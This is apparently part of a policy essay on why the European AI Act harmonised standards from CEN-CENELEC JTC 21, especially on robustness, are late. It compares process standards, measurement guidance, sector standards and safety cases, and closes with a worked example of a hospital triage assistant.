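JTC 21 had adopted the quality-management project by September 2024, when the European Trade Union Confederation reported it in its newsletter on AI standards (ETUC, 2024). The draft was the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry, but it failed there. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), too few national members voted in favour, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. Reviewers also sent 1,288 comments, which would have taken 107 hours to discuss at five minutes each. The project's editor instead drafted a response to each comment,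 and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss the requests to reconsider those responses.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* confirms that the revised text was approved in June 2026. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) says the formal vote closed on 11 June, so this standard did not use the option of skipping that vote. It was published in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, the standard gained its legal effect on 14 October.

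The whole project took about two years. If JTC 21 had started it in May 2023 and worked at the same pace, it would have finished close to the original deadline. The committee could hardly have started then, because the Act's requirements for quality management were not final until 2024. But most of this standard's delay came from the late start rather than from a gap in the science.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers governance, control over a system's life cycle and documentation. The committee argued about the standard at length, but did not have to choose a test or a pass mark for the product.

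### The robustness standard starts again

JTC 21 first planned to cover robustness, logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy in a single "trustworthiness framework", but then divided it in two. According to DIN, the German standards body, CEN and CENELEC started Part 2, on accuracy and robustness, on 15 May 2025, a month after the original deadline for the finished standard. The plan was to write "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular applications.

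For a while Part 2 moved quickly. The Serbian standards body, ISS, lists a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026. In late January, experts spent two days considering requests to change the editor's answers to comments. The working group then had a final version and was about to send it to the Commission for a check before the public enquiry. At the end of 2025, the committee had expected that enquiry to open on 11 February.

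By July 2026 the number prEN 18229-2 belonged to a document on transparency. According to DIN, CEN and CENELEC began separate projects on 4 August for accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5, prEN 18229-5). DIN lists no draft for either. Robustness has therefore gone from one of five subjects in a single document to half of a second document, and then to a document of its own.

At its latest confirmed stage, the robustness standard is a registered project without a public draft. DIN's catalogue does offer an English draft of CEN's prEN 18229-2, dated January 2027, under the old title "Accuracy and robustness". But this is probably the transparency document, because its abstract describes requirements for the transparency of AI systems, which matches the new numbering.

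The experts may have kept their text under the new project number. They may have split Part 2 so that the Commission could cite the accuracy half without waiting for the robustness half, or because the robustness half had run into trouble. DIN's entries don't include a reason. CEN and CENELEC's abstract of Part 4 no longer mentions a method for adapting the requirements to particular applications, although the draft may still contain one.

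The new dates leave little time. EN 18286 took about eight months from the start of its public enquiry to publication, and the Commission took three more to cite it. If a robustness draft entered enquiry in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, a provider could rely on it from about December 2027, when the first high-risk duties begin. Skipping the formal vote could save some time, but the eleven months already include EN 18286's failed first vote.

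### The case for missing science

Adam Leon Smith, who works on AI standards and chairs an industry consortium, names novelty as one of three causes of the delay. Smith says that the regulator asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art", and that some of the AI Act's requirements do not appear in any existing international standard.

Robustness is a good example. None of its existing measures has a natural pass mark, and Article 15 calls for new measures, which a committee cannot copy until someone else develops them.

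The drafts chosen for the fast track also fit this explanation. They dealt mainly with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). All three raise hard measurement questions, such as whether a dataset represents the people on whom a hospital or employer will use the system.

The working group had a final version of its robustness text in January 2026, even though the science of robustness was still unsettled. A committee that lacks a test can tell each provider to choose its own and give reasons. The missing science is more likely to cause trouble at the next step, when the European Commission checks the draft. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it would assess whether standards offer a "guaranteed level of protection". It would be difficult to guarantee any particular level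 with a standard that lets every provider choose its own perturbations and limits.

The cybersecurity draft shows that this check can delay a standard. In late 2025 the Commission reviewed a working draft and listed the improvements needed for it to give a presumption of conformity, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. ETUC's newsletter does not record whether the faults lay in the technical methods or in how the draft matched the law. The robustness draft was also restarted, but there is no public record that the Commission rejected it, so it is only a guess that the restart had the same cause.

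Science cannot supply everything the committee lacks. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge". The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* pointed out that the standards bodies would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect those rights. Better experiments could show how often a recruitment tool rejects qualified women, but not how large a difference between men and women the committee should tolerate.

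### The case for slow institutions

At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. The committee did have many participants, though, and about 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for that meeting. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith counts hundreds of experts from 35 countries and describes the committee as the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the standards community has seen.

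A large committee can still lack the right specialists. A consumer advocate or a management auditor may greatly improve a standard but be unable to specify a test for distribution shift. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21* was a public appeal for experts on robustness and accuracy, which later became separate projects. At the end of 2025, the group working on datasets also needed more contributions.

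A large committee has more work to do, because everyone can comment and the committee has to answer. The risk-management draft drew more than 400 requests to reconsider the editor's decisions, even before the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reported that this enquiry would run until the end of July 2026. The committee also divides the work among several groups whose documents refer to one another, so it needed a separate forum to look for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms.

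In 2024, JTC 21 declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, citing the specific European context. That may have been the right decision, since the AI Act covers fundamental rights and ISO/IEC's definition of safety does not, but it meant that European experts had to write more of the text themselves.

The attempt to go faster then caused a dispute. CMS reported that several committee members thought a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would threaten consensus, and that some drafters expected the changes to seriously harm the standards. CEN and CENELEC answered that the measures were temporary, that the working groups would still see each draft and that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. The critics' concern about timing was reasonable, because if a draft skips the formal vote, a provider may have to base its compliance on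 a first edition with known faults that the committee has put off fixing until the second.

The fast track has not yet met its goal. The boards wanted the standards by the last quarter of 2026, but in late October the only one available was EN 18286, which had gone through the ordinary vote.

The shortage of experts does not clearly favour the institutional explanation. An institution can fix a shortage by paying specialists or recruiting them earlier, but a field without agreed methods also has few people who know how to standardise them, and those few may disagree. More robustness researchers would speed up the drafting if the problem was the amount of work, but they might add to the disagreement if the problem was which attacks or perturbations to require.

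### Two checks: cement and conformity assessment

Laboratories have long known how to test cement, for example by measuring the load that crushes a hardened sample. Yet Smith reports that the revision of the European cement standard, EN 197-1, has been under way for more than a decade, and that the industry has had to look for other ways to comply. Smith also mentions repeated delays under the EU's machinery law, and says that makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some cybersecurity duties until 2025.

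Cement shows that a European standard can be very late even when its subject is old and its tests are familiar. The lateness of the AI standards is therefore not enough to show that science is the reason, but the comparison doesn't rule science out either. Smith comments that AI is presumably a little "harder" than cement. AI is also harder because JTC 21 has no earlier edition to revise, whereas the cement committee was revising an existing standard.

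Two of JTC 21's own projects, on quality management and conformity assessment, make a closer comparison. The committee had adopted both by the same September. It wrote both documents under the same rules, and both mostly describe procedures. But the conformity-assessment team had to be relaunched in late 2025, with a plan to reach public enquiry by February 2026, and the standard was still in development that July. A lack of robustness metrics is a poor explanation for that delay. The cause was probably something more ordinary, such as not having an editor available.

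### The order in which the documents arrived

| Document | Main content | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Procedures | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Procedures, with judgements about acceptable risk | Public enquiry until the end of July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Records | Public enquiry by June 2026 |
| prEN 18285, conformity assessment | Procedures | In development |
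| prEN 18283 and 18284, bias and datasets | Procedures and measurements | Due to go to the Commission by mid-June 2026 |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Technical requirements | Under revision in late 2025, after the Commission's review |
| prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5, accuracy and robustness | Requirements for measured performance | New projects since August 2026, no public draft |

Every document in the table missed both deadlines, including those that need no new measurement. EN 18286 appeared 15 months after the original deadline. Causes that affect the whole committee, such as impossible deadlines, a late legal text and a heavy load of comments, are enough to explain a delay that long.

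The documents that depend most on measurement are further behind. Accuracy and robustness are at the bottom of the table, even though their combined draft was nearly ready for enquiry in January. JTC 21's other publications follow the same pattern. Besides EN 18286, the major ones that Portail Qualité lists are three technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, and none of them sets a result that an AI system must reach in a test.

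So institutions probably account for most of the delay that all the standards share, while missing methods are a plausible cause of the extra delay for accuracy and robustness. The evidence for this second cause is thin, because it comes from about ten documents, only one of which is finished, and they differ in more than their need for measurement. For example, the quality-management team could learn from the international management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, while the robustness team had no comparable model. The conformity-assessment standard doesn't fit the pattern either, since it needs little measurement but is still late.

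The order of publication also does not show why the experts restarted the work on robustness. The working group's minutes might explain why, but they are not public. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. The Commission's digital department replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing who the experts worked for, although seven Commission officials were registered as observers on the committee.

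The group complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that a few large companies dominated the work. In a letter to the Commission's president, reproduced in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee. But she considered the lack of access to agendas, minutes and membership a significant issue, because harmonised standards form part of EU law. She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). According to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she still asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed.

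Secrecy does not necessarily slow a committee, and publishing every agenda might even add to its work. But if the robustness group's minutes were public, outsiders could see whether its members spent the spring of 2026 arguing about perturbations and thresholds or waiting for comments from Brussels.

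## What standards can be written before the gaps close?

A committee can write a standard without an agreed test or pass mark. The standard can specify how providers should organise their work, specify how testers should run and report a test, limit the conditions in which people use a product, or require a written argument that the product is safe. Each approach leaves a different part of the problem for others to solve.

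| Option | What it demands | What it leaves open | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process standard | Procedures, records and named responsibilities | The pass mark | A provider follows every procedure and sells an unsafe product |
| Measurement guidance | A stated purpose, a suitable test and a full report | Whether the result is good enough | A careful test measures something unimportant |
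| Sector standard | Hazards and tests for one defined use | Every other use | Conditions change, or nobody thought of a hazard |
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use | How much evidence is enough | The author collects only favourable evidence |
| Layered standards with a list of methods | General rules, plus methods for each field | The choice among the listed methods | Nobody keeps the list up to date |

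### Process standards

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets an AI policy and objectives, assesses its risks and its systems' effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside body can certify that this management system meets the standard, but the certificate does not cover the accuracy or robustness of any product.

The JRC objects that existing international AI standards tend to protect the organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act protects individuals. These aims can diverge. For example, if a bank's scoring system rejects reliable borrowers from a small minority, the bank loses little business, but those borrowers do not get loans.

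The European quality-management standard, EN 18286, starts from the law instead. In CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, "quality" means compliance with the AI Act and leaves out customers' expectations, which the older quality standard ISO 9001 includes. JTC 21 revised the text after the enquiry, so the published wording may differ. Under the draft, a provider must:

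- turn the legal requirements into explicit features that engineers can build and verify;
- write test plans with numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting the results, and describe the test conditions so that others can repeat the test;
- link each version of the system to its documents and to the companies it supplied;
- keep purchased components, such as a licensed model, under the control of its own quality system;
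- monitor the system after sale, and define what counts as a breach, such as a single event, several events within a period or a gradual drift;
- investigate serious incidents, and look for the causes when something does not conform.

The provider chooses the numerical limits. The companion draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), similarly requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The criteria must cover each risk that remains after the provider's safeguards and all the remaining risks together. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, including deliberate misuse. The draft may still change, since DIN (2026) took comments on it in Germany until 11 November.

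A well-run process can still produce an unsafe system. A provider could set a lax limit, have a manager approve it, test the product against it and file the results correctly. An auditor might question whether the criteria were objective, but the draft contains no number to compare them with.

The usual reply is that a process standard creates records and duties. The draft on quality management requires the provider to make a specific person or role responsible for approving risk controls. The provider must also produce documents for auditors and keep them for at least as long as it expects the system to last. If the product injures someone, an investigator can find out which version was running, which limit it had passed and who accepted that limit. A manager who knows this may choose a stricter limit. CEN-CENELEC make a similar case for the published standard, saying it translates legal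 requirements into "practical processes which can be verified".

The strength of this reply depends on who reads the records. For most uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, so outsiders might not read the records until something has gone wrong.

Some of the draft's duties also assume more knowledge than providers have. To decide how to stop a fault from recurring, a provider must find its causes, but the best methods for tracing an agent's mistake still choose the wrong step about half the time on natural failures. The provider's requirements for its system must be complete, verifiable and free of conflicts. But accuracy and robustness often conflict, and a requirement such as "does not alarm frightened patients" is hard to verify. A provider might drop it or replace it with something easy to count, such as the number of alarming words.

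A committee can make the opposite mistake and demand proof that nobody knows how to give. Suppose a standard required providers to demonstrate that a chatbot never recommends a harmful dose. If experts had not agreed on a method of proving this, providers would have no way to comply. The draft lets a provider rely on other standards or its own technical solution instead, but the provider must then supply "objective evidence" that it meets the legal requirement, and it has no such evidence. A careful company might keep its product off the market while a less careful one declared that its own tests were enough.

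Wording also determines whether a provision is binding, because in standards "shall" marks an obligation and "should" marks a recommendation. The draft says that providers "should consider" consulting people whose rights a system may affect, although it calls consulting workers "essential" in its example of recruitment software. An auditor could not fail a provider merely for skipping the consultation.

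### Guidance on measurement

Measurement guidance covers how to run a test but leaves others to decide whether the results are acceptable. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft of voluntary practices for testing language models with automatically scored benchmarks. The draft covers choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

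Nine countries and the EU built on this draft in *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance for outside evaluators. It tells them to write down why they are testing and what concept they want to measure before they pick a benchmark. They should check an automatic judge against human judgements on a representative sample. They should always score every model the same way, but may vary the prompts to find out the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's abilities. The guidance also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour what a machine can score easily.

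Rules like these would prevent many of the faulty comparisons in jailbreak research, such as giving one method 392 tries and a competing method only one. But the Network's guidance excludes attacks on safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, and leaves most problems specific to agents to other documents. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so a laboratory could follow all of it and report a failure rate of 2%, and the buyer would still have to work out whether that rate is acceptable.

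A newer draft gives evaluators even more freedom. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The AI system goes through a set of "events" that produce data on the concepts the organisation cares about. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), this replaces reliance on "one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital could include an event for patients who write in slang and another for parents describing a baby's symptoms. But if two hospitals each design their own assessment, their results may not be comparable. An organisation could also choose objectives that its product already meets.

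NIST had explained its caution a year earlier in its *Outline* (2025) for a possible international standard on testing AI. The agency judged that the field was "developing too rapidly" for specific technical requirements and that some objectives cannot become testable criteria.

The outline also distinguishes *verification*, which checks a system against its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the system suits its intended use. Validation requires knowledge of the user, but according to the outline, the developer who understands a model rarely sees how customers use it, and the customers usually don't understand the model.

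### Road vehicles: from a hazard to a test

A sector standard can combine the two kinds of knowledge by covering a single use. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for the AI components of vehicles, including their training data and the evidence for their safety.

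ISO 21448 requires developers to look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances in which a weakness in the design leads to dangerous behaviour. The 2018 crash in Tempe, which happened before either document existed, shows how an engineer could follow this requirement from a hazard to a test:

1. The hazard is that the car fails to brake for a person crossing the road.
2. The triggering condition is someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from a crosswalk.
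3. The weakness is that the software discards the person's earlier positions whenever it changes its classification.
4. The engineer changes the software so that it keeps those positions, as Uber later did.
5. The engineer sets a detection distance. At 43 mph, the car needed about 27 metres to stop. If it takes half a second to recognise the danger and start braking, it travels almost 10 metres more, so it must detect the person from at least 37 metres away.
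6. The training and test data must then include people pushing bicycles at night, at that distance and beyond.
7. On a closed track, a dummy pushes a bicycle across the car's path, at several speeds and angles. The car passes if it stops every time.

The track test covers only known dangers, so ISO 21448 also requires a search for unknown ones, for example by driving on public roads. The developer sets the target for this search, as under the process standards. If it tolerates one needless emergency stop per 100,000 hours, it needs about 300,000 hours without one to be 95% confident of meeting that target. That would take 100 cars about four months of driving day and night.

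Limiting the conditions of use makes this work manageable, as with a self-driving taxi that operates only in one city and in dry weather. But the evidence weakens when those conditions change, for instance when electric scooters become common in the city after the developer has tested there.

### Safety cases

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles and other products that drive without human supervision. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It doesn't set a braking distance or detection rate. It lists many topics the developer must consider, such as unusual road users, maintenance and faulty sensors. It also requires an independent assessment, and measurements after release that show whether the claims still hold.

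In the Tempe example, the claim might be that the car stops for people who cross outside crosswalks. The argument would be that it detects them early enough and brakes hard enough, and the evidence would include the track tests, the brake measurements and a review of the software. This format suits AI because a developer can combine several kinds of evidence, none of which would be enough alone.

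But whoever writes a safety case usually wants the product to go on sale. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review*, an official inquiry published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They had treated the safety case as paperwork rather than a search for hazards.

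One remedy is to have a reviewer write down every reason a claim might be false and require the author to answer each. This works better if the reviewer can see unfavourable results and does not depend on the author for future work. Reviewers of AI systems would still disagree about how much evidence is enough, because they have far less experience to draw on than reviewers of aircraft or brakes.

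### A few general rules or many specific ones

The horizontal approach has the practical advantage of requiring many fewer documents than a separate set for each sector. JTC 21 has struggled to finish even about ten. The JRC, which favours a few broad standards, warns that too many requirements, especially abstract ones, would be "highly counterproductive". It also wants the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for a provider to work out how to apply them.

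Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a robustness standard can be both general and prescriptive. They point out that the Commission's request allows specifications for particular uses and that the Commission expects them where relevant. Where a standard can't cover every purpose, the Commission expects it to offer at least a range of technical options and guidance on choosing among them.

Their alternative has three layers. A horizontal standard would define the terms, principles and minimum evidence. Below it, a standard for each field would list the perturbations that matter there, with their causes and remedies. For medical scans, these might include the scanner model, the radiation dose and the patient's size. The third layer would be an online repository of recommended tests, benchmarks and supervised test environments, maintained by the European standards organisations. Providers could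 propose new methods and report how well the existing ones worked.

This could solve the problem of the two disease classifiers, one of which was tested only against attacks and the other only on a new population. A standard for medical images could require both tests, or a written reason for leaving one out. The repository could also replace a benchmark once most products could pass it, without waiting years for a new edition of the standard.

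The repository has a legal weakness, however. The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard in the Official Journal, and Tamponi and colleagues accept that providers' contributions would be only informative until an official update. A provider that used a better method from the repository might therefore have less legal protection than one that used an outdated method from the cited edition. Providers would also have a reason to propose methods on which their own products do well, and somebody would have to keep the repository current. The OECD already has a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, but Tamponi and colleagues describe it as out of date.

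Tamponi and colleagues have the better argument on the technical question, because a perturbation that matters for X-rays may be irrelevant to credit scoring. But a committee could start with a few fields where people already agree on the main hazards, and leave the rest to the horizontal rules.

### A hospital triage assistant

Suppose a company licenses a language model and uses it to build a triage assistant for hospitals. Patients arriving at the emergency department describe their symptoms on a tablet. The assistant asks follow-up questions and proposes one of five urgency levels, which a nurse confirms or changes. The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. The main hazard is that the assistant rates someone who needs immediate care as less urgent than they are, such as a man having a heart attack who describes it as "a bit of indigestion".

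Under the two European process drafts, the company sets its own limit. It decides that the assistant may underrate the urgency of at most 2% of patients who need immediate care. It then tests the assistant on 300 past emergencies, and the assistant underrates three, or 1%.

An auditor can check that the company chose the limit before the test, that the right person approved it and that the tested version is the one on sale. The auditor can also repeat the test. With 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 2.6%, which is above the limit. The quality-management draft does not specify whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to this upper bound.

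The auditor has no basis for deciding whether 2% is tolerable. In a department that sees 600 such patients a year, an assistant that just met the limit would underrate 12 of them. If a competitor chose a limit of 5%, its assistant could underrate 30, and both companies could still conform. The auditor might also object that nurses wrote the notes for the 300 past cases in medical language, while the assistant's users will write in their own words. That criticism is fair, because the draft requires tests that suit the intended purpose, but the draft gives no method for deciding how many patient-written cases would be enough.

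If the standard required a safety case instead, the company would have to argue that the assistant and the nurse are safe together. It might claim that together they underrate at most 0.2% of these patients, because the assistant misses 2% and the nurse corrects nine out of ten of those misses. The auditor could then see that the claim depends heavily on the nurse. If a tired nurse at night corrects only half of the misses, the combined rate is 1%, and the department underrates six patients a year instead of about one. The auditor could ask for a trial with simulated patients, in which the assistant deliberately proposes some wrong levels, and count how many the nurses correct.

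| Auditor's question | Process standards | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company set its limit before the test? | Yes, from the dated test plan | Only if the case includes the plan |
| Is the limit tolerable? | Cannot be settled | Cannot be settled, but the company has to defend it |
| Do nurses correct the assistant's mistakes? | Mainly from procedures and training records | From the trial with simulated patients |
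| Did the company leave out bad results? | Partly, from the test records | Not from the case alone |
| Does the licensed model's training data contain relevant errors? | Rarely; the supplier holds the data | Rarely, for the same reason |
| Why did the assistant underrate a particular patient? | Often cannot be settled | Often cannot be settled |

The two options work better together, because an auditor with the complete test records can check whether the safety case leaves out an unfavourable trial. Neither option supplies the 2% figure, but a committee of emergency doctors, nurses and patients could set it in a standard that covers only triage assistants. The standard could also require the trial with simulated patients. The committee would have to decide how many underrated patients a hospital may accept in return for shorter queues, but it would decide in public and before anyone was hurt.
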